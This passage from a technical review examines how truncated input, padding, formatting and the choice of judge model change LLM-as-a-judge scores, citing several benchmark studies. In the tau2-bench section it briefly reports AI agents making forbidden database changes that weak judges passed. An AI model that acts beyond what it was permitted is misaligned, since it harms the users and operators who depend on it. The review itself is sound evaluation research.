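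The wiki kept its advantage on the share of claims that the judge called unsupported. Retrieval's share fell from 36.4% on the rerun with truncated passages to 12.1% with full passages, but the wiki's was 7.1%. After the correction, retrieval therefore had the higher share of fully supported claims, while the wiki had the lower share of unsupported ones. Most of the remaining claims were partially supported.

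Cochran also tested a version of the retrieval system that broke each question into smaller ones. The limit had cut the evidence for 200 of this version's 219 cited claims, and its supported rate rose from 19.2% in the first run to 32.4% on full passages. Cochran didn't rerun this version with truncated passages, so we can't tell how much of the 13.2-point rise came from truncation and how much from drift. If such a rerun had raised its rate by 1.3 to 3.8 points, as it did for the other two systems, the truncation effect would be about 9 to 12 points.

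The corrected analysis still depends on one step with truncated input. Claude Opus 4.7 saw only the first 600 characters of each source when it split the answers into claims, and Cochran did not repeat that step. The step takes citations from the answers themselves, so the missing source text may have mattered little, but the rescoring could not test this.

### Full text does not make a judge valid

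A truncation effect shows that a judge's scores changed, but checking whether the new scores are right requires an outside standard. Cochran had two people who were not authors read the full passages and label 100 of the cited claims, 50 from each system. This check first revealed the truncation. The judge had been fairly consistent with itself, but a judge that keeps receiving the same truncated input can keep making the same mistake.

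Before the labelling began, Cochran decided that the judge would count as validated if it agreed with the annotators at least 70% of the time on whether a claim was supported, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.40.

| Comparison | Claims in agreement, out of 100 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 94 | 0.81 |
| Judge in the first run, with each annotator | 54 and 50 | 0.23 and 0.19 |
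| Judge on full passages, with each annotator | 69 and 65 | 0.40 and 0.33 |

Restoring the text increased the judge's agreement with each annotator by 15 claims, but it still fell short of the required 70% with both. The first result missed by one claim, and with a sample of 100, the true rate could easily be above 70%. The annotators never settled their six disagreements on this question. If they had, the judge would have agreed with their joint labels on 64 to 70 claims, depending on what they decided, so it might just have reached 70%. Even then, it would have agreed with the annotators much less often than they agreed with each other.

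Much of the disagreement between the judge and the annotators in the first run seems to come from truncation. In that run, the judge called 14 retrieval claims unsupported that both annotators considered supported. All 14 cited a passage longer than the 1,500-character limit, and for 13 of them, some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the cutoff. When given the full passages, the judge called ten of the 14 claims supported and four partially supported.

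The remaining disagreement arose because the judge was stricter than the annotators. In every case, the annotators called a claim supported and the judge called it partial or, occasionally, contradicted. Both were told to be strict, but in the first run the judge had used "partial" for 40 of the 100 claims, while the two annotators used it for 10 and 3. The judge was also stricter on wiki claims, whose passages were never cut, so more text could not have fixed the problem.

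The annotators found 78% of the sampled retrieval claims supported. For the wiki, one found 78% and the other 86%, and the difference from retrieval was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Their labels therefore don't establish a citation advantage for the wiki or confirm retrieval's 12.3-point lead in the judge's corrected ranking. On full passages, the judge's supported rate was about 24 points lower than the annotators' for retrieval and 37 to 45 points lower for the wiki. The judge's strictness may have penalised the wiki more and created much of retrieval's new lead, though the comparison is rough because the annotators labelled only a sample.

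Both annotators marked 16% of the retrieval claims as unsupported. For the wiki, the first annotator marked 6% and the second 10%. Neither difference is significant under a conventional test (p = 0.11 and 0.37). The test Cochran had fixed in advance gives p = 0.049 for the first annotator and 0.28 for the second, but it applies only to the claims in this study, not to the systems in general.

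## Separating length and format from missing text

The truncated-input control measures the total effect of a cut. Part of that effect may come from length rather than the content of the missing text, because restoring the text also makes the report longer. Some judges favour longer texts regardless of content, and some check long texts less thoroughly than short ones, so the whole report is not a neutral reference.

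Padding the cut reports helps to separate the two influences. In the invented example, judge B gives the cut reports 54 and the whole reports 70. Suppose the evaluator fills each cut report up to its original length with irrelevant text, and B gives these versions 57:

total effect = effect of length + effect of content

70 − 54 = (57 − 54) + (70 − 57)

16 = 3 + 13

This split is only approximate, because B may also penalise the padding for being irrelevant, which would hide some of the benefit of length. The result also applies only to B. Most of the studies below found that judges differ in how much they react to length and format, so a correction measured on one judge may not suit another.

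Anyone measuring the effect of length also needs to rule out hidden truncation. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) tested automatic evaluators of translations. Their performance held steady up to 256 tokens of source text and then fell rapidly. Most of them accept no more than 512 tokens for the source and translation together, so at least part of the fall comes from this limit rather than from length itself. An evaluator that avoided the limit by moving a window across the text did only slightly better on long texts than a similar one that didn't, which suggests that length also hurt performance.

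### Deleting one section

In a deletion test, the evaluator removes everything in a report that answers one rubric question and has the judge score the report again. If only that question's score falls, the judge is responding to the missing content. If all the scores fall, the judge is probably penalising the report for being short or looking unfinished. If none fall, the judge may never have used the deleted text.

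Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, ran this test on financial research reports written by AI agents. They built their rubrics from 3,079 reports by Chinese financial institutions. Each rubric contains questions, such as which capabilities give an oil producer an advantage over its peers. Each question has several required results, such as a comparison with named peers, and a judge checks each result against a list of yes/no items. A question's score, from 0 to 1, is the average share of items passed across its required results.

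The test used 30 reports, written by three agents on ten tasks, and two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna. The researchers analysed only 27 of the 30 deletions because they had chosen the target questions before finishing the rubrics, and three of those questions were not in the final version.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Target question, before deletion | 0.64 | 0.57 |
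| Target question, after deletion | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Target questions with a lower score | 20 of 27 | 22 of 27 |
| Average change, questions sharing no deleted text | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| The same questions on an unchanged rerun | 0.025 | 0.029 |

Scores on the target questions fell by 0.43 points with one judge and 0.38 with the other, while scores on unrelated questions changed about as much as they would on any rerun. The drop therefore came from the missing analysis and not simply from the report being shorter. The two drops were similar, so a single correction might have worked for both judges.

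Scores on questions that shared some of the deleted text changed by 0.19 on average with both judges, compared with 0.11 and 0.08 on an unchanged rerun. Several rubric items can depend on the same passage, so an evaluator should list them all before deleting it.

The rubric in this test measures only completeness. If it also rewarded accuracy, deleting text could raise some scores, so the evaluator would need to predict for each item whether the score would rise or fall.

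### Adding text that says nothing new

Wang and colleagues also made the 30 reports 40% longer, either with irrelevant text from another kind of research or by duplicating paragraphs. DeepSeek's scores, out of 100, fell by 1.4 points with irrelevant text and 2.1 with duplicated text. This looks like a penalty for padding, but DeepSeek's scores had fallen by 2.5 points when it simply graded the unchanged reports again. These are the effects relative to each judge's own rerun, with 95% intervals:

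| Padding | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Duplicated text | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

Neither judge showed a detectable gain, but with only 30 reports the test could exclude only effects above about 3 points. Smaller rewards for length are plausible. Across the 980 reports in the study's main comparison, longer reports scored higher, by 9.2 points for each unit of log length with DeepSeek and 5.7 with GPT-6-luna. For a report that is 40% longer, this predicts:

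9.2 × ln(1.4) = 3.1 points with DeepSeek

5.7 × ln(1.4) = 1.9 points with GPT-6-luna

Longer reports may earn these points by containing more of the required analysis, in which case padding would add nothing. If length alone earned them, padding would add the full 3.1 and 1.9. DeepSeek's interval for duplicated text excludes 3.1, but its interval for irrelevant text includes it, and both of GPT-6-luna's intervals include 1.9. The padding test therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

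The two judges may also respond to length differently. GPT-6-luna scored reports 8.0 points lower than DeepSeek on average, and the gap tended to be wider for agents that wrote longer reports. If we add 8 points to every GPT-6-luna score, the agent with the longest reports still scores about 0.9 points lower than it did with DeepSeek, while the agent with the shortest reports scores about 1.4 points higher. Both differences are small and could be due to chance.

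The scoring method may have protected both judges from padding. Each judge first selected the passages relevant to a question and then graded only those, so it could discard irrelevant text before grading. A judge that reads everything and gives one overall grade doesn't have this step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test wordy filler on the report's own topic, which is harder to filter out.

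*Judging the Judges* did test on-topic filler, though with short answers. A model expanded answers to 50 questions from an average of 64 words to 178. The expansions were meant to add detail but no new facts. Five judges then chose between the short and long versions. The score is the share of choices for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and +1 means the judge always chose the longer answer.

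The study also had the judges choose between the complete and cut versions of the 25 answers mentioned earlier. A judge that favours length would choose the longer text in both tests, while one that responds to content would choose the complete answer over the cut one but show no preference for filler. The last column gives the results of a format test, where +1 means the judge always chose the formatted version.

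| Judge | Preference for filler | Chose complete over cut | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer, but they differed on the filler test. With 50 pairs, the margin of error on a filler score could be as large as 0.28, so GPT-4o and Claude may have had no real preference. The gap between Claude and Llama, however, is too wide to be easily explained by chance. Restoring missing text would probably raise Llama's scores partly just because the report is longer, and a correction based on Llama would be wrong for Claude.

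The preference also depends on the prompt. When the judges had to reason step by step, GPT-4o's score for filler rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. An evaluator who changes the judge's instructions should therefore repeat the padding test. It is also useful to check the length of the padded texts, because in 16 of the 50 pairs the model's "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. The study therefore scored each choice by which answer was actually longer.

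### The same content in another format

To test the effect of format, the evaluator needs two versions of each report with identical words, one with headings, lists and tables and one in plain text. The evaluator can confirm that the words match by stripping the formatting codes and spacing from both versions and comparing hashes. If the plain version loses the columns of a table, the test measures the effect of lost information as well as the effect of format.

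*Judging the Judges* tested the effect of format by comparing plain prose with Markdown. Each judge compared 50 pairs in both orders. A model wrote the two versions in each pair to have the same content, but small differences in wording may remain. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, while GPT-4o had only a slight preference.

Formatting can make a text easier to read, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. Two people, one of them the study's author, judged 30 of the same pairs and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of those pairs, and the other four judge models chose it in 73% to 97%. Two annotators are too few for a precise comparison, but most of the judge models seem to have favored formatting much more than human readers did.

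The preference also varied by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose Markdown every time for mathematics questions, but their preference scores for creative writing were only +0.25 and 0. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing (−0.45). Each of these figures comes from 20 comparisons. Because the preference varies by subject as well as by judge, subtracting a fixed number of points for formatting would not correct for it. Step-by-step reasoning only reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. Converting all reports to the same format before judging is more reliable.

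There is less evidence on format for long research reports. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *DeepResearch RewardBench* that removing the web addresses from such reports hardly changed the accuracy of general-purpose LLM judges. They also examined 52 wrong verdicts by hand and attributed four (7.7%) to judges mistaking length, organisation or visual formatting for quality. That share might be higher elsewhere, because they compared only reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other.

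### More text in one call

Length can change a judge's verdicts even when the evaluator doesn't add, remove or reformat any text. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, had three judges mark the errors in machine translations in three language pairs. The judges received the same texts as short segments (averaging 103 tokens, counting source and translation), whole documents (507 tokens) and random groups of five documents (2,713 tokens).

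These judges found fewer errors as the amount of text per call grew, whereas a judge that read everything equally closely would find the same errors each time. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whole documents, its error lists averaged about 300 tokens. When it judged a document's segments separately, the combined lists came to about 1,000 tokens. In a large sample of ordinary chat conversations, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens, so the judge may have stopped at a length typical of chat replies.

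A truncated-input control could overstate the effect of truncation if the judge lists about as many faults in a whole report as in half of one. The restored half would earn credit for its content, but the judge would not record its faults, so the whole report would score too high.

Input length affected the judges differently. Domhan and Zhu measured how often each judge ranked two translation systems in the same order as human annotators. This accuracy fell with longer inputs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, but they don't report a similar fall for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing judges on short texts could therefore give a different result from comparing them on long texts, even if every judge received identical input.

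They tried several remedies:

- Giving the judge five worked examples of about the same length as the text barely increased the number of errors it found, and ranking accuracy still fell.
- Asking for an overall score as well as a list of errors didn't remove the effect of length either.
- Showing the judge the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time kept the number of errors much steadier, especially for GPT-4o. On long texts, the marked errors also matched the human annotations better.
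- Training GPT-4o on 43,307 examples of all three sizes, with errors marked by people, also made its error counts steadier and kept its ranking accuracy high.

The sentence-by-sentence method needs one call per sentence, although providers can reduce the cost by storing the repeated part of the prompt. It also can't penalise a translation for leaving out a whole sentence, because each call covers only a sentence that is present. For research reports, the equivalent would be a missing limitations section. The trained version of GPT-4o marked fewer errors in segments and documents than the other methods did, yet it ranked systems well, so marking many errors doesn't prove that a judge is good.

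All three judges date from 2024, and even the longest inputs were much shorter than a typical research report. Newer models may handle texts of this size better. An evaluator can easily test this by giving a judge the same report both whole and in sections, and comparing how many faults it lists each time.

### Whole reports or pieces

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with newer judges and research reports in *Time to REFLECT*. They edited one passage of a report to introduce a fault, such as an unsupported citation, and had a judge score the original and edited versions separately. The judge succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score, so a tie counted as a failure. The table shows the success rates on 200 such pairs when judges scored whole reports and when they scored only a piece of each.

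| Judge | With rubric, whole / piece (%) | Without rubric, whole / piece (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 / 34.0 | 10.5 / 25.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 / 45.5 | 14.5 / 37.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0 / 55.3 | 32.0 / 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5 / 56.9 | 12.5 / 23.2 |

Every judge did better on pieces than on whole reports. The gains varied so much between judges that no single correction for length could fit the results. With a rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 24.4 points and Qwen3-32B only 6.0. Without one, Qwen3-32B gained the most and GPT-5.4 the least. The order of the judges changed too. With a rubric, Qwen3-32B had the highest success rate on whole reports and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest on pieces.

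The same pattern appeared in 140 pairs of research traces, which record each step an agent took to reach its report. With a rubric, GPT-5.4 scored 37.1% on whole traces and 55.7% on single steps, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.1% and 55.4%.

The gains probably overstate the benefit of splitting a real report. In the trace prompts, the judge received the earlier steps and scored only the step the researchers had edited, so it didn't have to find the fault among dozens of sound steps. An evaluator who doesn't know where the faults are must score every piece and combine the results. If a fault lowers one piece's score by 2 points and the report has 30 pieces, the average falls by less than 0.07. Reporting the lowest-scoring pieces alongside the average would make such a fault easier to see.

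Some faults are also easier to detect in the whole text. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at noticing that a report had drifted off topic when they read all of it. An evaluator could therefore check citations and individual claims piece by piece, and check relevance and consistency in a separate call with the whole report.

### One report at a time or several together

Placing several reports in the same prompt makes the input longer but can make a judge more accurate. Liu and colleagues assembled 331 groups of two, three or four reports on the same question and tested whether judges could identify the better ones. Judges were more accurate when they compared the reports directly than when they scored each one alone. The average difference was 24.8 percentage points for pairs, 26.0 for groups of three and 28.4 for groups of four.

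Scoring reports one at a time worked badly because the judges gave most of them similar marks, usually 80 or 85 out of 100, so many tied. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 50.6% of pairs when it scored the two reports separately and 80.0% when it compared them directly. The second report gives the judge a point of comparison, which mattered more here than the extra length.

Judges differed greatly in how they handled additional reports. GPT-4.1 chose the better report in 91.9% of pairs but the best of three in only 60.1% of groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with three reports, choosing the best in 91.3% of groups, compared with 81.9% of pairs. The pairs and the groups of three contained different reports, but both judges saw the same pairs and the same groups. The order of the reports also changed accuracy by up to 7 points.

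These accuracies measure agreement with other AI judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini set the correct order using detailed rubrics, and human reviewers then removed groups whose order they completely disagreed with. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have benefited from its similarity to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Clustered scores can also hide an effect in a truncated-input control. A judge may detect the difference between the cut and whole versions of a report and still give both 85. An evaluator who finds no effect should therefore check how many different scores the judge uses. Liu and colleagues suggest that scoring a report on its own requires a detailed rubric with items a judge can verify. *RubricAtlas* uses yes/no items of this kind, and both judges' answers to them changed when a single analysis was missing.

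## Studies that measured the judge effect and the input effect

Two studies from 2026 measured both effects and reached opposite conclusions. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* concludes that the judge's input matters more than the choice of model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, conclude that the choice of model is the largest source of variation. Three more studies help explain the conflict. None of the five had several judges score both full and truncated versions of long research reports, so they provide only indirect evidence of how truncation affects the scores of such reports.

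### Cutting transcripts or changing the judge

Im came closest to comparing truncation with a change of judge. The study used tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents handle requests from simulated airline and retail customers and can change records in a database. A judge read the transcript of each conversation and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The program that prepared the transcripts kept at most 600 characters of each tool result and removed the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters.

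The original judge was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Two people labelled 120 of the 2,160 episodes, and Im had gpt-4.1-mini grade those 120 again from the full transcripts. Two stronger OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also graded the full transcripts. Agreement below is the share of episodes in which the judge's verdict matched the human label on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. The shares are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes.

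| Judge | Transcripts | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | Cut | 0.584 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Full | 0.604 |
| gpt-4.1 | Full | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full | 0.737 |

Restoring the missing text raised agreement by 0.020, with a 95% interval from −0.017 to 0.063. On full transcripts, replacing gpt-4.1-mini with Sol raised agreement by 0.133 (0.016 to 0.250), while replacing it with gpt-4.1 raised it by 0.013. The judge effect was therefore more than six times as large as the truncation effect with Sol, but smaller than the truncation effect with gpt-4.1. The interval for Sol overlaps the interval for restoring the text, so the study doesn't firmly establish that changing the judge mattered more.

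The truncation effect may be small mainly because gpt-4.1-mini was a weak judge. With full transcripts, it wrongly passed 38.5% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.1%. Passing every episode would have given an agreement of 0.568, so the judge had little accuracy to lose. In 11 of the labelled episodes, the annotators confirmed that the agent had changed the database when it should not have. Gpt-4.1-mini passed 10 of these from the full transcripts and all 11 from the cut ones. Because it missed nearly all of these errors even with the evidence available, removing evidence could make little difference.

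Sol caught five of those 11 errors in the full transcripts, so the cuts might have reduced its accuracy more. Im didn't give Sol the cut transcripts, so one of the four combinations of judge and input is untested, and the interaction between judge and truncation is unknown.

The full transcripts ranged from 2,542 to 26,195 characters, and only 57 of the 120 exceeded the main limit of 12,000. If all of the 0.020 gain came from those 57, their own gain would be about 0.04, ignoring the sampling weights. Some shorter transcripts had still lost text from tool results, since the average result in the retail episodes was 976 characters. Even the longest transcript was about 6,000 or 7,000 tokens, well below the median for the research reports in LongJudgeBench.

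Restoring the text changed eight of the 120 verdicts, five from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. In the main experiment, two calls with the same text gave different verdicts in 1.8% of episodes, equivalent to about two in 120. The cuts therefore probably affected a few verdicts, although the changes largely cancelled out in the average. Im compared the new run with the original and didn't rerun the cut transcripts alongside it. The model version was fixed, which makes drift less likely, but rerunning them would have given a better estimate of how many verdicts change by chance.

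### Extra text can help one judge and mislead another

Im also tested whether judges did better with the policy document that the agents were supposed to follow. Nothing was missing from the transcripts in this test, and all three judges graded them with and without the policy. In this table, the wrong verdicts are shares of all episodes:

| Judge | Agreement, without / with policy | Wrongly passed, without / with | Wrongly failed, without / with |
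|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.604 / 0.615 | 0.385 / 0.385 | 0.011 / 0.000 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.617 / 0.615 | 0.331 / 0.340 | 0.053 / 0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 / 0.580 | 0.131 / 0.000 | 0.132 / 0.420 |

The policy hardly affected the two weaker judges but made Sol much stricter. Comparing Sol with gpt-4.1-mini gives a large interaction in the share of episodes wrongly failed:

(0.420 − 0.132) − (0.000 − 0.011) = 0.299

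The policy also reverses the judge effect on agreement. Sol's agreement was 0.133 higher than gpt-4.1-mini's without the policy and 0.035 lower with it. An evaluator who tested the judges under only one of these conditions could easily choose the wrong judge for the other condition.

With the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden database changes, compared with five without it. But it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 episodes that the annotators considered fully correct, up from 11 without the policy. If the test had included only known failures, the policy document would have appeared to fix the judge.

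Sol may have held the agents to a stricter standard than the annotators did. The annotators had agreed to count an agent as compliant if it corrected its mistakes before the conversation ended, and a judge that penalised every mistake would fail many of those episodes. The study doesn't test this explanation.

In other settings, extra text misleads the weaker judges. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess answers to factual and mathematical questions with and without the accompanying reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made weaker judges more likely to accept incorrect answers. Stronger judges were more selective, and the reasoning sometimes made them more accurate. Both the fluency and the factual accuracy of the reasoning affected the verdicts.

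A length limit that removed such reasoning could therefore raise a weak judge's accuracy while lowering a strong judge's. An evaluator who averaged the two changes might find no effect of truncation. The pattern didn't hold in the policy test, where the added document barely affected the weaker judges and led the strongest one to reject good work.

### Withholding the source

The main evidence in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* comes from giving judges an answer or claim with or without the source needed to check it. The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose list price is 10 to 17 times Gemini's. On the 1,100 claims discussed earlier, adding the source raised each judge's balanced accuracy by about 0.2, while switching judges changed it by at most 0.022, whether or not the source was included.

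Another test asked the judges to quote the errors in answers written from retrieved passages. It used 250 answers containing errors that human annotators had marked and 50 without errors. The researchers scored the quotations with F1, which combines precision, the share of the flagged text that was wrong, and recall, the share of the wrong text that the judge flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

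Opus 4.8, the most capable judge, reached an F1 of only 0.217 without the passages, while a mid-tier judge that had them reached 0.336. Using a more expensive judge therefore did not make up for the missing source. In error-free answers, the judges flagged 73% to 80% of the text when they lacked the passages and 25% to 57% when they had them.

The choice of judge mattered more once the source was available. F1 ranged from 0.185 to 0.217 without the passages and from 0.336 to 0.476 with them. The best and worst judges with the passages differed by 0.140, while no two judges differed by more than 0.032 without them. The interaction between those two judges must therefore be at least:

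0.140 − 0.032 = 0.108

Balanced accuracy on the 1,100 claims showed almost no interaction. The two tests used different material and asked for different kinds of verdict, so judges can judge equally well whether a claim is supported but locate errors with different precision.

The study found a larger interaction when it measured whether the judges' comments were useful. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered questions, received a judge's comments and revised its answers. An automatic check then determined how many answers were correct. Without the necessary material, the judge lacked the supporting facts for the general questions and the problem statement for the maths problems. The table shows the change in the percentage of correct answers after one revision:

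| Task | Judge | Material withheld | Material supplied | Input effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.7 | +1.3 | 5.0 points |
| General questions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7.3 | +15.7 | 23.0 points |
| Maths problems | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.7 | −2.0 | 1.7 points |
| Maths problems | Claude Haiku 4.5 | −3.7 | +5.7 | 9.4 points |

Supplying the material made Haiku's comments useful on both tasks but improved Gemini's much less. An evaluator who tested only Gemini on the maths problems might conclude that the missing problem statement hardly mattered. On a third task, instruction following, the input effect was between 16 and 19 points for both judges, so the interaction between judge and input also depended on the task. The researchers describe the Haiku runs as exploratory, although two further runs gave changes in the same direction every time.

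Giving the judge more material sometimes made its verdicts worse. When Gemini checked news summaries against the source article, its balanced accuracy was 0.769. Adding a correct summary written by a person lowered this to 0.618, because Gemini then flagged 70% of the correct sentences instead of 31%. The researchers think it treated facts missing from the human summary as errors. In an exploratory test on questions with a single correct answer, providing that answer along with the source raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. Whether removing a reference answer makes a judge less accurate may therefore depend on how many answers are acceptable.

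These tests are a poor guide to the size of a truncation effect in long reports, because the judges always received the complete answer or claim and the researchers withheld the whole source. A program that cuts a report usually leaves much of the evidence in place, and the earlier test with 11% of the source suggests that this may be enough for checking individual claims. But that test missed its preset standard because false complaints rose. For summaries of long documents, giving the judge the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. The researchers suggest that the judge couldn't use a source that long.

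Other reasons for caution are that the three authors work for a company, Hosho, and that two of the three judges belong to the same price tier. The authors wrote 83 specific predictions before running the experiments and tested 81 of them. Only 32 met the standard set in advance, although 50 of the results went in the predicted direction. The authors report these failures in detail, but they recorded the predictions in a private repository without an independent timestamp, so outsiders can't confirm when they wrote them. The evidence for the gain from the source itself is better than the evidence for most of the theory, because the gain appeared with all three judges and was positive in all 11 datasets that make up the 1,100 claims.

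### Ten judges on short texts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the instructions and the judge but never removed any of the text being judged. Ten models rated the sentiment and toxicity of more than 500 sentences each. They also judged whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct, given the verified answer. For the ratings, the researchers combined each model with three levels of prompt detail and four numerical scales. For the question answers, they combined each model with the same levels of detail and two levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before replying.

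They measured the effect of each choice by changing only that choice and averaging the size of the resulting changes. In the table, bias is the average difference from human ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7. Leniency is the share of a judge's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. "Near-agreement" answers are the 124 on which at least 90%, but not all, of the judge configurations agreed. "Ambiguous" answers are the 47 on which fewer than 90% agreed.

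| Outcome | Prompt detail | Rating scale | Reasoning effort | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment bias, points | 0.05 | 0.06 | | 0.08 |
| Toxicity bias, points | 0.15 | 0.19 | | 0.15 |
| Accuracy, percentage points | 0.4 | | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Leniency, percentage points | 18.1 | | 2.3 | 23.2 |
| Leniency on near-agreement answers | 43.3 | | 0.2 | 38.4 |
| Verdicts changed on ambiguous answers | 17.5% | | 13.5% | 36.5% |

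The model had the largest effect in four of the six rows. The rating scale had a larger effect for toxicity, and prompt detail had a larger effect for leniency on near-agreement answers. Averaged over both rating tasks, changing the scale moved the bias by 0.13 points, while changing the model moved it by 0.11. The paper's conclusion that the model dominates is therefore broader than its results support. The conclusion fits the direction of the bias better, because changing the model reversed the direction in 83% of comparisons, while changing the scale reversed it in 40% for sentiment and 53% for toxicity.

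Much of the effect on toxicity ratings came from one unusual scale, which ran from −3 to 3. Judges seem to have read zero as neutral, although it was meant to be the midpoint between no toxicity and extreme toxicity. When this scale was excluded, the choice of scale moved toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points. The ranking of possible causes therefore depended on whether the researchers included this one badly suited scale.

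The differences in leniency also need careful interpretation because they are based on few errors. On average, judges graded 96.5% of the 600 answers correctly and made about 21 errors each, so one more wrongly accepted answer can shift a judge's leniency by several points. The average difference in accuracy between models, 1.2 points, corresponds to about seven answers.

The correct labels also depended partly on the judges' own verdicts. When at least 90% of the configurations agreed on an answer, their majority verdict became the label, which settled 553 of the 600 answers. This makes the judges look more accurate if they share a mistake, and it may make them look more alike. A person labeled the other 47 answers, and changing the model changed more than a third of the verdicts on those.

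Some of those changes would probably have occurred on any rerun. Reasoning effort had no significant effect on the verdicts, yet changing it altered 13.5% of the verdicts on the ambiguous answers. Subtracting that figure as a rough estimate of chance variation leaves about 4 points attributable to prompt detail and 23 to the model. The evidence for a large judge effect is much stronger on the ambiguous answers than the average over all 600 answers suggests.

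Judge and input also interacted in the rating tasks. GLM-5.3 agreed most closely with human toxicity ratings under four combinations of prompt and scale but came ninth under two others. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the three best judges of sentiment on seven-point scales and among the three worst on a scale from 0 to 100. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three judges, which reduced the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third in their tests.

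### More judges can mean a larger judge effect

A judge effect depends on which judges the researchers compare. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, 26 judges scored the same 15 Thai bar-exam essay answers from 0 to 10. Each judge received the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer, so differences in input can't explain their disagreements.

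In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The grading rules don't specify how to score this. One human examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. The LLM judges' average scores for the same three answers ranged from 2.33 for GPT-5.4 Nano to 8.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. On the other 12 answers, their averages ranged from 4.71 to 7.41, even though the paper describes agreement on those answers as universal.

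Before collecting any scores, the researchers chose three of the judges for closer study: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Their average scores across the 15 answers were 5.93, 6.13 and 6.20, and their averages on the three disputed answers differed by less than 0.2 points. The full panel shows that the choice of judge can matter a great deal, although someone who compared only these three could reasonably conclude that it hardly matters.

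The researchers also ran two tests of the input effect on the three judges. In one, they removed the grade definitions from the prompt and kept the model answer. In the other, they removed the model answer and kept the grading rules. Neither test shortened the candidate's answer, so they measure how much the judges rely on grading material, not the effect of truncating an essay.

The choice of judges would affect how to interpret such a test. If removing the grading rules changed a judge's average by half a point, the change would exceed the largest difference between the three selected judges, 0.27 points, and support the claim that input matters more than the judge. But it would be far smaller than the differences across all 26 judges.

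### Why the conclusions conflict

The studies removed very different things. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges without a source had to rely on their own knowledge and on clues in the answer. Most of them did little better than chance, which made the input effect large and limited how much one judge could outperform another. Im kept the beginning and end of each transcript, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not change the assessed text. Comparing all the evidence with none will produce a larger input effect than changing the wording.

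Cochran's correction showed that the amount of text removed matters less than whether the judge needs that text for the verdict. The tau2-bench study also supports this. Full transcripts hardly helped gpt-4.1-mini, but a simple program did well using one fact the judges never received, which was whether the task required a database change. The program compared this with whether the agent had made a change, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.766. Sol reached 0.737 from the full transcripts, a difference that could be due to chance.

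The studies also used different sets of judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged over every pairing of ten models from several companies, while *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* used three models. Neither set represents the choice a particular evaluator faces. Someone deciding whether to replace gpt-4.1-mini with Sol needs the difference between those two judges, which could be much larger or smaller than an average over other models. Similarly, an evaluator with a 12,000-character limit needs the effect of that limit, and the effect of withholding every source could be misleading.

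Finally, the choice of outcome measure can determine which effect looks larger, even with the same judges and inputs. Sol with the policy document looks excellent when measured by how many forbidden changes it catches, but poor when measured by how many good episodes it passes. Accuracy can also hide opposite kinds of error, since judges with almost equal accuracy differed in leniency. In COMPLEXIF, changing the judge moved pass rates by several points but barely altered the ranking of the graded models, which would matter a great deal to a developer with a fixed pass mark but very little to one who only wanted to know which model came first.
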